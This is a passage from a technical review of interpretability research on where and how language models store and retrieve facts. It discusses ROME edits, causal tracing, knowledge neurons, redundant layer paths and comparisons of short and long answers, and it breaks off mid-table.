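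Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a mechanism for such an override. They start from activation patching, but instead of replacing an MLP's whole hidden vector $k$, they replace only its component along one direction $v$ of length 1. Patching from subject A into subject B gives

$$k_{\text{patched}} = k_B + (v^T k_A - v^T k_B)\,v$$

Suppose $v$ is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions, $v = (n + d)/\sqrt{2}$. Along $n$, the two subjects differ, but the MLP's output matrix $W$ maps $n$ to zero, so this difference never reaches the rest of the network. Along $d$, the subjects are the same, but a change in this direction would alter the model's answer. The patch then changes the MLP's output by

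$$Wk_{\text{patched}} - Wk_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n^T k_A - n^T k_B)\,Wd$$

The size of the change comes from $n$, which the model doesn't use, and its effect on the answer comes from $d$, which normally carries no information about the subject.

A toy MLP with two hidden entries shows how this works. Its output matrix drops the first entry and passes on the second. The hidden vector is (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower, so the output is 0 for both, and exchanging the whole vectors has no effect. But patching from the Eiffel Tower into the Space Needle along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (0, −1), with an output of −1. If this output leads later layers to predict "Paris", the patch has changed the answer through an MLP that normally contributes nothing to it.

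Makelov and colleagues found such directions for real facts in GPT-2 XL. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the answer from one subject's object to another's, and patching along it often did so. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ maps to zero, and patching the entire hidden vector had a negligible effect.

The connection to ROME is that a rank-one edit also acts along one direction. The edit adds $ab^T$ to $W$, so for any hidden vector $k$ the output changes by $(b^T k)\,a$. Makelov and colleagues looked for an intervention on the activations that does nearly the same while leaving $W$ alone. It subtracts $(v^T k)\,v$ from the hidden vector, with $v$ now of any length, and changes the output by $-(v^T k)\,Wv$. To match the edit, $Wv$ must point in the direction of $a$, and $v^T k$ must vary with $k$ in the way that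 $-b^T k$ does, up to a scaling factor. The solution has the form

$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ a constant. Since $u$ has no effect on $Wv$, it can take whatever value brings $v^T k$ closest to the edit. There is plenty of room for this in GPT-2's MLPs, because $W$ maps three-quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space to zero.

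For ROME edits on CounterFact in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions raised the new object's probability by similar amounts and disturbed the MLP's other outputs to a similar degree. Without $u$, the activation intervention's rewrite scores fell below 0.001, so its success depended almost entirely on a component that normally does not affect the model's output.

Makelov and colleagues expect usable directions in most MLP layers between where a model computes some information and where it uses it. In a separate task about names in a sentence, they found one even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers. If they are right, a rank-one edit can succeed in many layers whatever those layers normally do, so its success doesn't show that the edited layer contained the fact. They still don't regard such an edit as a failure, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

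ROME normally edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, and the close match begins just above that, at layer 20. This explanation therefore accounts well for successful edits above layer 18, which most need explaining, but less clearly for those at layer 18 or below. Hase and colleagues also obtained most of their results in GPT-J, which Makelov and colleagues did not test.

### More than one sufficient set of layers

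A different explanation is that the model can compute the same fact in several ways. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of layers that is enough to process the subject.

For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search works as follows:

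1. The experimenters find the earliest layer after which the state at "Angela Merkel" needs no more processing. They copy the state from that layer into all later layers and check that the model still answers "German".
2. They run the same prompt with a different subject, Bill Gates, and save its states.
3. They send Merkel's state through only a few chosen layers, and fill the skipped layers with the states for Gates. If the answer is still "German", the model can do without the skipped layers.
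4. Starting from the embeddings, they skip as many layers as possible at each step until they reach a state that is sufficient for the answer.

The early end point from the first step gives the "primary" path. A second search, without this limit, looks for an alternative.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
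| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts, they could also join the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer. They conclude that the model does not retrieve a given fact in any single layer or unbroken range of layers.

The alternative paths run through late layers partly because the search skips as far ahead as it can. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with an earlier state of the same subject instead of states for another subject, the paths ended even later, at layer 17.7 on average in LLaMA. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may never use these paths in a normal run. The experiments show what the layers can do, but they don't establish that the model stores each fact several times.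 Each layer in a path contains both attention and an MLP, so a path doesn't identify particular weights.

Redundancy helps explain why a trace with one clear peak need not mark the only place a fact could be stored. But redundancy alone would make edits harder, because an unedited second copy could still supply the old answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at a step the computation depends on, which may not be where the fact is stored. This is plausible, but they made no edits to test it.

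### Grammar in the same neurons and layers

If localization methods detect where facts are stored, they should give different results for behaviour that involves no facts. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied them to grammar. A model that writes "those horses" rather than "that horses" is following a rule of English, not recalling a particular fact about horses.

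One study tested grammatical agreement with the same kind of attribution method that others had used to find knowledge neurons. Across 1,000 sentence contexts in BERT, one neuron stood out for the plural words "these" and "those", and a different one for "this" and "that". By several measures, grammatical agreement was about as concentrated in a few neurons as the ParaRel relations were. The neurons for grammar and for facts were also in the same layers, near the top of the network.

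Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's choice between singular and plural forms, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's correct choices.

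Causal tracing showed less similarity between facts and grammar. When Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL, they could no longer distinguish an early site from a late one. This agrees with Saynova and colleagues' finding that the early site appears clearly only for recalled facts. But Niu and colleagues report that many traces of facts also lack distinct early and late sites, so they don't use the presence of two sites to separate facts from grammar.

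"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLPs store patterns of "token expression" and not knowledge. Part of its evidence is a ROME edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache. The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This is good evidence that the edit changed an association with particular words. Whether such associations count as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. An MLP could also hold both grammatical patterns and facts, so finding grammar in the same layers doesn't show that the facts are elsewhere. The results do show that a small set of important neurons is not specific to factual memory.

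Niu and colleagues accept that tracing and editing results do not match, but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change it. They think this understanding has been too narrow, because editing methods such as ROME leave out attention and the rest of the circuit.

### Optimal edits at random places

An edit that works at a chosen location is stronger evidence that a behaviour is localized there if the same edit fails at random locations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that even this control can mislead. They tested truthfulness, not the recall of particular facts, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer incorrectly because of common misconceptions. Their model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

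They began with an existing method that trains a simple classifier on each head's output, picks the 16 heads that best separate true from false answers, and adds a fixed vector to each. Editing the chosen heads improved the model's answers much more than editing random sets of 16 heads did, which looked like strong evidence for localization.

But the classifiers and the added vectors rely on the same activations, so the method may simply work best on the heads it selects. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. If $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, the edit changes the residual stream by

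$$\Delta r = (a^T o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of heads they edit, and training adjusts both $a$ and the vectors $b_h$. Edits of this kind at the 16 chosen heads were about as good as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers. Edits at random sets were often just as good. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and found five where an edit to one head was as effective as the full fine-tuning. None of the five had scored well with the classifiers.

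These edits are less local than their names imply. The vectors $b_h$ are restricted to the selected heads, but the strength of the change depends on $a$, which can take input from every head in the layer. The change made at "one head" can therefore depend on information from up to 32 heads.

The result also applies only partly to facts. Truthfulness is a general tendency that affects many answers, and a model may well represent it in more places than it represents a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. The edits changed attention heads at every word of an answer, whereas ROME changes an MLP and relies on a particular subject. Wang and Veitch say that the narrowest reading of their results concerns truthfulness and this one method. Their general argument is logical: if an edit at a random place works equally well, success at the chosen place cannot distinguish it from other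 places. For facts, the high rewrite scores across nearly all of GPT-J's layers support this point more directly.

Their experiment is also a reason to be cautious about Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME works best at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. That peak might be due to ROME rather than the layer, and nobody can tell which without comparing the best available edit at each layer.

### Editing the lookup stage

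Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that another kind of localization is a good one. Methods like causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output, so they can rank components that extract and format an answer above those that look it up. If an edit changes only the extraction, the old fact remains in the model, and a question in another format may recover it.

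Their alternative is to find the MLPs that carry out the lookup, the stage that Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. They used two procedures on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B:

- For a set of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the model's internal states. They selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly.
- For CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that affect the output directly. Then they looked for the MLPs that have the largest effect through those components.

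They edited the model by fine-tuning only the selected components. The training loss had one term for the new answers, one for facts that should stay the same, and one for ordinary text. They gave most methods the same number of trainable parameters, so the lookup edits had no size advantage. They replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, training on prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of".

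Then they asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new answer more than 40% more often than models edited using other localization methods. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information when causal tracing had determined where to edit, but only about 20% when the edits were to lookup MLPs.

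The classifiers gave similar evidence. After edits placed by causal tracing, they could still detect the original sport in early layers with almost perfect accuracy. After lookup edits, the original sport was much harder to detect and the new one appeared in earlier layers. This evidence is somewhat circular because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to choose the layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

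The advantage varied by task. When the task was, for example, to change every basketball player's sport to golf, most methods did about equally well, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, lookup edits produced the new answers most reliably for paraphrases and multiple-choice questions, and had fewer side effects on neighbouring subjects. Retraining did not distinguish the methods on CounterFact, because it restored hardly any of the original facts after any of the edits.

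This study and the regression in GPT-J are compatible. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt or to a paraphrase in the same format, and many edits pass that test. Guo and colleagues used tests that more edits fail, so the choice of location could affect the results more. They also changed dozens of facts at once by fine-tuning, which may depend more on location than writing a single fact with ROME does.

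The lookup MLPs are close to what Meng and colleagues had in mind. In this comparison, the idea that early and middle MLPs add facts about the subject did fairly well, but an automatic ranking by effect on the output failed.

### Two inferences from edits to storage

A successful edit is good evidence that the edited layer stored the fact only if edits usually fail in layers that don't store it. ROME can change a model's answer for the Space Needle's location to Paris by editing layer 18, but this alone doesn't show that layer 18 stored the true location. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't. These percentages are invented, but they are close to ROME's scores in GPT-J. One success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, raising a 10% probability to 10.3%.

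A lookup edit that survives a change of format and resists retraining is better evidence of where the fact is stored than a high rewrite score, because edits at other places did worse on the same tests. But an early edit may be robust because all later steps depend on its output, whether or not the edited weights originally stored the fact. Changing a component that assembles the subject's name could have a similar effect.

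A successful edit at one layer also does not show that the fact was not stored at another, because an edit can override a fact without removing it. If an edit at layer 25 makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, layer 18 may still store its original location. ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", and the method does not require the weights that produced "Seattle" to change. For example, the athletes' original sports could still be read from early layers after the model had learned to give different answers. Guo and colleagues also cite Patil and colleagues, who had earlier recovered the original answers to edited facts from a model's intermediate states.

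The mismatch between traces and edits therefore removes one source of support for the traces, but it doesn't prove that they point to the wrong layers. The remaining evidence comes from the traces themselves and concerns activations, not weights. To show that particular weights store a fact, an experimenter would have to remove something from them, find that the model loses the fact in every format and cannot easily relearn it from related examples, and show that equally large changes to other weights do not have the same result. The retraining test on athletes comes closest to this, although it replaced facts instead of removing them and left about a fifth of the information recoverable.

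## Whether the same components act in running text and long answers

The most direct way to test whether the template mechanism also operates in ordinary text is to trace the same fact in the same model, once in a template and once in running text. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have done this in full. The nearest experiment compares answers to single questions with answers to five-part queries. Other experiments look at lists of answers, web sentences and idioms.

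### The missing comparison

A test could compare the template "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the running text "We had lunch at the market, rode the lift up the Space Needle and then caught the last ferry out of". A model that can recall the tower's location could continue both with "Seattle". If Meng and colleagues are right about a general mechanism, restoring the middle-layer MLP outputs at "Needle" should recover "Seattle" in both texts. If the mechanism depends on the prompt, the important positions and layers should differ. Neither result would show which weights store the fact.

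A useful comparison would have to meet several conditions:

- The model gives the right city in both texts with similar probability, since Saynova and colleagues found that traces look different for answers with low probability.
- The running text doesn't name the city before the point where the model has to supply it.
- The experimenter also compares two templates for the same fact. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the running text or from any change of wording.
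- The experimenter checks whether the components that matter in the template are enough to produce the answer in the running text.

The condition about naming the city matters because models readily copy answers from their context. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Phi-2 on 1,209 known facts, with and without a retrieved text that contained the answer. With the text present, blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by only 5%, while blocking attention to the answer's tokens in the text lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Tracing a paragraph that had already mentioned Seattle would therefore mostly measure copying.

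Researchers have run similar tests for grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for subject-verb agreement also works in other templates and in naturalistic sentences. On most variations of one template, the circuit scored 81–88% on a test of whether intervening on it is enough to control the verb, compared with 83% on the template itself. The circuit did not carry over when an adverb followed the distracting noun. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applied activation patching to 20 sentences with embedded wh-clauses from a collection of English web text. Facts are harder to test this way because few sentences reach a point where the next word completes a fact the model knows, whereas almost every sentence has a verb.

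Recent work on factual recall still uses short prompts. *Relation Before Entity* uses eight families of fill-in-the-blank prompts, some of which cover plurals or past tenses rather than facts about the world. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* considers only single-word predictions.

### The same question alone and in a set of five

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. Its benchmark, SLAQ, has five questions on each of 600 topics from Wikipedia, half of them popular and half obscure. A model answers each of the 3,000 questions separately, then answers a longer query for each topic that combines its five questions. One query asks for a discussion of the Punic Wars that covers when the first war took place, how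 long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and "what he famously crossed Italy with".

An OpenAI model generated the questions from the Wikipedia articles. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues checked them by hand and found errors in 77 of the 3,600 short and long queries. A Google model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

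They tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Most answered 30–50% of the questions correctly, and all but the two smallest did better when they received the questions one at a time. For nearly every model, the answers in the two formats were both right or both wrong on 73–78% of questions. If a model were right 40% of the time in each format and the results were independent, this would happen on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of questions. The formats therefore draw on some of the same knowledge, although for every model most of the agreement came from questions that it got wrong both times.

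Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues think that handling several facts makes retrieval progressively harder. However, the model that wrote the questions may have put easy ones first, as people tend to do. The researchers didn't shuffle the questions or report whether accuracy falls in the same way when each is asked alone, so the drop may have little to do with position.

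The long queries can also change a question's wording. The fifth question about the Punic Wars uses Hannibal's name when it is asked on its own, but only "he" in the long query. A model that has just named the wrong general is likely to get this question wrong too, even if it has learned about Hannibal and the elephants.

Correct answers also tended to follow correct answers. Accuracy rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors. This may be partly because earlier answers influence later ones, but a simpler explanation is that a model knows more about some topics than others, so one that gets four facts about the Punic Wars right is more likely to get the fifth right.

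*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives another reason why long answers become less accurate: models run out of facts they know and start adding doubtful ones. When the researchers asked for two parts of a person's life instead of one, a larger share of the stated facts was correct. For early life and career, the share rose from 86.02% to 88.27%. This can't directly explain the fall in accuracy in SLAQ, where the query determines which facts the model has to give. Still, a decline in accuracy doesn't by itself indicate a different recall mechanism.

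### How SLAQ compares components

To compare the internals, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used zero-ablation, which sets the output of one attention head or MLP layer to zero. For component $c$ and answer token $t$, they define

$$\text{importance}(c,t) = \frac{\text{logit}_t^{\text{base}} - \text{logit}_t^{\text{ablated}}}{\text{logit}_t^{\text{base}}}$$

If the logit of "Rome" is 20 in a normal run and 17 without a certain head, the importance of that head is 3/20, or 0.15. The set $C_t$ for that token is built by ranking all components by importance and adding them from the top until the set recovers at least 90% of the original logit. At this threshold, the sets always recovered the original token.

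They compare the sets for the short and long answers in two ways:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_{\text{short}} \cap C_{\text{long}}|}{|C_{\text{short}} \cup C_{\text{long}}|} \qquad \text{containment} = \frac{|C_{\text{short}} \cap C_{\text{long}}|}{\min(|C_{\text{short}}|, |C_{\text{long}}|)}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If one set has 8 components, the other has 10, and they share 5, the IoU is 5/13, or 0.38, and the containment is 5/8, or 0.63. Containment is higher because it doesn't count the larger set's unshared components. Two other measures correlate the importance scores themselves, one by value and one by rank, separately for attention heads and MLPs.

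Most answers have several tokens, and the two formats may word them differently. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues therefore matched each short answer by hand with the shortest span of the long answer that states the same fact. They calculated the similarity $M_{ij}$ between every token $i$ of the one and every token $j$ of the other, and used optimal transport to find the weights $\pi_{ij}$ that give the best overall match:

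$$\text{sim} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij} M_{ij}$$

Suppose both answers contain the tokens "241" and "BCE". In this invented example, the similarity is 0.5 between the two sets for "241", 0.4 between the two sets for "BCE", and 0.2 for the other pairings. The best match pairs each token with the same token in the other answer, so with equal weights the score is 0.45. Word order doesn't affect the score.

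The analysis covered four models from the Qwen family with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, it used 30 facts that the model gave correctly in both formats and 30 that the model gave correctly in only one, for a total of 240 pairs of answers.

| Measure | Correct in both formats | Correct in only one |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Containment | 0.552 | 0.499 |

All six measures were higher for facts that the model gave correctly both times, and the differences were statistically significant. The rank correlations, 0.909 for attention heads and 0.778 for MLPs, were much higher than the overlaps between sets. A simple classifier using all six measures told the two groups of facts apart with 76% accuracy (the abstract gives 78%), where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation for attention heads was the best single predictor.

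### Why the overlap is hard to interpret

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that models answer consistently when they use similar internal pathways in both formats. But when only one of the two answers is correct, the model has usually written different words in each. Components that help to write "elephants" may not help to write "horses", even if the model retrieves both in the same way. The lower overlap in components could therefore result from the different answers rather than cause them. A fairer comparison would use pairs in which the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

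The absolute level of overlap is even harder to interpret. If two sets each contained a random half of a model's components, their expected containment would be 0.5 and their expected IoU about 0.33, close to the measured values. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't give the sizes of their sets, so it isn't clear how far the overlap exceeds chance. The high rank correlations make it unlikely that the sets are unrelated, but components that matter for almost any text would raise the correlations even between unrelated facts.

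They also didn't compare two short wordings of the same question. Without this baseline, an IoU of 0.316 can't show that the model uses different components for long answers, because the components for two short wordings might overlap just as little. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some circuits when they changed only the template of a grammar task. The long format would make a large difference if short wordings of SLAQ questions had an IoU of 0.8, but no difference if they had an IoU of 0.3.

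Even a low overlap compared with such a baseline wouldn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, identified circuits for the same task using input words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit from one frequency band mostly worked for the others. In models above 70 million parameters, the part that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search within a single band also gave different circuits, which suggests that such searches find one of several adequate sets of components. For SLAQ, the informative test would be to run the long answer with only the components selected for the short one.

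Zero-ablation may also make a head look important simply because the head adds roughly the same vector in every text and later layers have come to rely on it. The "90% of the logit" criterion has no fixed meaning, since adding a constant to all logits changes this percentage but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with those from another input can be more precise, but consider suitable counterparts for long answers too laborious to build.

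The most important limitation for the localized mechanism is that SLAQ's sets list heads and layers but not positions. The same MLP could appear in the short-question set because it enriches the subject and in the long-answer set because it adjusts the wording at the end. SLAQ therefore doesn't test enrichment and extraction separately, and it doesn't test storage.

Averaging a score over the tokens of an answer can also hide differences between them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which the model's answer first becomes the top-ranked prediction. Single-token answers reached the top rank at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. In longer answers, the first token reached it only at layer 25 in both models, while later tokens did so at much earlier layers. Recall probably happens mainly at the first token, and the model may produce the rest of a name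 like "Hannibal Barca" just by continuing a familiar sequence.

All four models are small and come from the Qwen family. The overlaps might be different in Llama or Gemma, because early attention seemed to contribute more in Qwen than in the other families studied in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* The long answers are running text, but the queries list the requested facts in order, so the model always has an explicit cue for each relation, which a travel plan or a Wikipedia sentence often lacks.

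### Lists of answers

A model writing a long answer also has to take into account what it has already written. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied this with questions that have several correct answers, such as "List three cities from China", where the subject and relation stay the same but the model has to give a different object each time.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with questions asking for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The analysis included only lists with three correct answers. For Llama, this left 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because answers had to match the titles in the dataset exactly.

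Yan and Jia found that when a model lists three answers, such as cities in China, it promotes all three at every step and then suppresses those it has already given. At the last position, attention in the middle layers mainly brings in the subject, here "China". MLPs from the middle layers onwards then raise the logits of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together. From about layer 28, attention lowers the logits of the cities already listed, and late MLPs strengthen this effect. The model then outputs the remaining city with the highest logit.

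To separate what attention reads from different words, they introduced a method called Token Lens. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the subject, each head $i$ contributes

$$a_T^{(i)} = \sum_{j \in T} p_j^{(i)} v_j^{(i)}$$

where $p_j$ is the attention weight from the last position to token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector. Yan and Jia join the contributions of all heads in a layer, multiply them by the layer's output matrix and apply the logit lens. This shows which words the model promotes or suppresses as a result of attending to "China", and which as a result of attending to "Beijing".

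They also used causal tracing, adding noise to the subject in one run and to the earlier answers in another. Adding noise to the subject gave a pattern similar to the one from single facts, in which early MLPs mattered at the subject's tokens and attention in the middle layers mattered at the last position. So this part of the mechanism seems to still operate when the model has already written part of an answer.

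Two results fit less well with the account based on single facts. In Geva and colleagues' version of that account, attention extracts the requested attribute from the subject, but in Yan and Jia's lists, attention mostly carried the subject itself, and MLPs at the last position did more than attention did to promote the answers. Attention promoted the answers more visibly for cities than for songs and films, so how much each component contributes seems to depend on the relation.

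Noise on the earlier answers had about as large an effect as noise on the subject, with peaks of around 0.55 or more in the restored probability. Part of this is due to suppression, since a model that can't read "Beijing" may give it again. But when Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers, late MLPs also gave less support to new answers. The first city on the list apparently helps the model recall the next. In a long answer about Seattle, mentions of a market and a ferry could similarly help it recall the Space Needle, and a trace that damages only the subject's name would miss this.

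When Yan and Jia blocked the last position's attention to itself, they also found that late MLPs promoted the answers more strongly, a sign of compensation. This is another problem for zero-ablation, which can make a component look unimportant if other components compensate for its removal.

These experiments test extraction most directly and give indirect evidence of enrichment through the traces at the subject, but they don't test storage. Yan and Jia point out that they can't tell whether a layer recalls an answer from its weights or amplifies one already in the residual stream. The experiments also used only one template per dataset for each model, so the prompts were as fixed as those in CounterFact even though the outputs were lists.

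### Knowledge neurons in web sentences

The idea of testing template results on natural text predates causal tracing. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the knowledge neurons that Chen and colleagues later found to vary with the wording. Dai, Dong and colleagues used ParaRel prompts and BERT-base, a 12-layer model, and looked at MLP neurons at the blank the model has to fill. For each fact, they kept the neurons with high attribution scores in most of its wordings, which left about four. Switching these off reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

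They then checked whether the same neurons became active in sentences from the web. They used Bing to collect about 210,000 texts that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, and masked the object. For comparison, they collected 266,000 texts selected only for containing the subject, and masked random words. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in the texts with both, 0.019 in those selected by subject alone and −0.018 in randomly chosen texts.

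This is weaker evidence than it seems that neurons found with templates also work in natural text, because the two groups differ in the kind of word that is missing. The missing word is a place, a person or some other object of the right type in the first group, but it may be "the" or "went" in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word should be a capital city would produce the same difference without storing anything about Ireland. Facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of their roughly four neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none, so some of the neurons seem to represent the relation. Masking the objects of other facts with the same relation would have been a better control.

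For the capital of Ireland, activation was highest (6.36) in a sentence that calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland". It was only 1.27 in a sentence that calls Dublin perhaps the most iconic destination in all of Ireland, and −0.30 in one about enjoying the "Dublin experience". The neurons responded strongly to web sentences that read like a template and hardly at all to those that merely mention both names. Dai and colleagues take this as a success, because the sentences with low activation don't state that Dublin is the capital. They don't report whether BERT would still fill the blank in those sentences with "Dublin". If it did, it would probably rely mainly on other neurons.

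The web test measured only the neurons' activation. Dai and colleagues didn't switch the neurons off in the web sentences, so it's unknown whether the answers there depended on them. The neurons are at the blank, so the test concerns the last stage of producing an answer, not enrichment at the subject. It also doesn't show that the neurons store the facts.

Later work has made the neurons harder to interpret. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) assumes that a fact has the same knowledge neurons in a direct question and in one that requires reasoning, which Chen and colleagues' results make doubtful. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the attribution method to 20 prompts in another model and found that eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for nearly every prompt, whatever the fact. Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the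 probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, so those neurons can't have been the main source of the right answer in that model. The test was small, though, and doesn't show whether the same is true of BERT.

### Idioms and memorized passages

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, tried to find natural phrases that a model can complete only from memory. Each phrase had to have a single correct ending in any context, and that ending had to be predictable only from the whole phrase. "Make a mountain out of a molehill" qualifies, but "It's raining cats and dogs" doesn't, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". Their collection has 814 idioms, of which GPT-2 Medium completes 364 correctly.

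They applied the logit lens at every layer and compared these idioms with Wikipedia fragments of similar length. For memorized idioms, the right word first rose to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 Large, this took about 20 layers. The probability then climbed steeply to more than 0.6. In the Wikipedia fragments, both changes were gradual and the final probability was about 0.2.

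The pattern was similar for facts. GPT-2 Medium correctly completed 786 of 17,855 template statements designed to exclude easy guesses, and these showed the same two phases. However, the probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues suspected that the drop occurred because facts, unlike idioms, usually have more than one acceptable continuation. In 82 of the 100 predictions they checked, the top five words included several correct continuations.

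The difference between the idioms and the Wikipedia fragments could arise because idioms require recall rather than ordinary prediction, or because the model is more confident about how idioms end. When a phrase has only one possible ending, a model that completes it correctly will nearly always give that ending a high probability. Separating the two explanations would require Wikipedia fragments whose next word is just as predictable because of grammar. The fragments also can't show how a model recalls a fact in prose because, like the Wikipedia sentences that Saynova and colleagues traced, they weren't chosen to lead up to a known fact.

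Haviv and colleagues also switched off most of the MLP neurons in up to three consecutive layers of GPT-2 Medium. Doing this in early layers often changed the model's prediction for the last word of a memorized idiom, but doing it in upper layers rarely did. They infer that the model stores and retrieves memorized phrases in early layers. But they ran this test only on memorized idioms, and removing the early MLPs might disrupt other predictions just as much. Switching off neurons in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom, which suggests general damage. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about storage, though it does describe how an answer emerges at the last position, which is part of extraction.

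Longer memorized passages don't seem to come from a single lookup. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how the words of a memorized passage depend on the text that triggers it. Some words did not depend on the trigger at all but on other words, as an object did on the verb before it and a closing bracket on the opening one. No state at the trigger contained the whole passage, and the model may reconstruct it word by word with different mechanisms. If a travel plan works the same way, "Seattle" may depend on the tower's name in one sentence and on a nearby phrase in the next.

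Enrichment at the subject is easier to test in natural text than the later steps. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' method of copying a subject's state into a new prompt works with a state from any sentence. An experimenter could take the state at "Needle" in "Space Needle" from each of a hundred travel articles, insert it in place of X in "The city where X stands is" and count how often the model answers "Seattle". Because the new prompt supplies the relation, this test would not show how the model extracts the city in the article itself. To measure how much the surrounding article contributes, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with states from text that contains only the tower's name.

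## Whether recall works the same when the subject is described or other text intervenes

Natural text may refer to a subject without naming it. Even when it does name the subject, the surrounding sentences can change what the model retrieves or suggest a different answer.

### A subject inside someone else's story

Liu and colleagues wrote nine stories, one for each relation in their data, including the one about Alex's arrival in Germany. In the story for a company's headquarters, a person walks into the lobby, and the model has to output the city that person is in. In the story for native language, the person finds a letter that the subject wrote home as a child. The researchers paired each story with a direct prompt for the same fact. They invented the person's name so that it would not hint at a country, and discarded any name that occurred in the large text collections they searched.

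They tested 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese on nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three solved examples of the same relation came before every question. The table shows English accuracy for five of the relations, as an average of the nine models' separate results:

| Relation | Facts | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 336 | 90.3% | 85.0% |
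| Headquarters | 51 | 81.3% | 76.5% |
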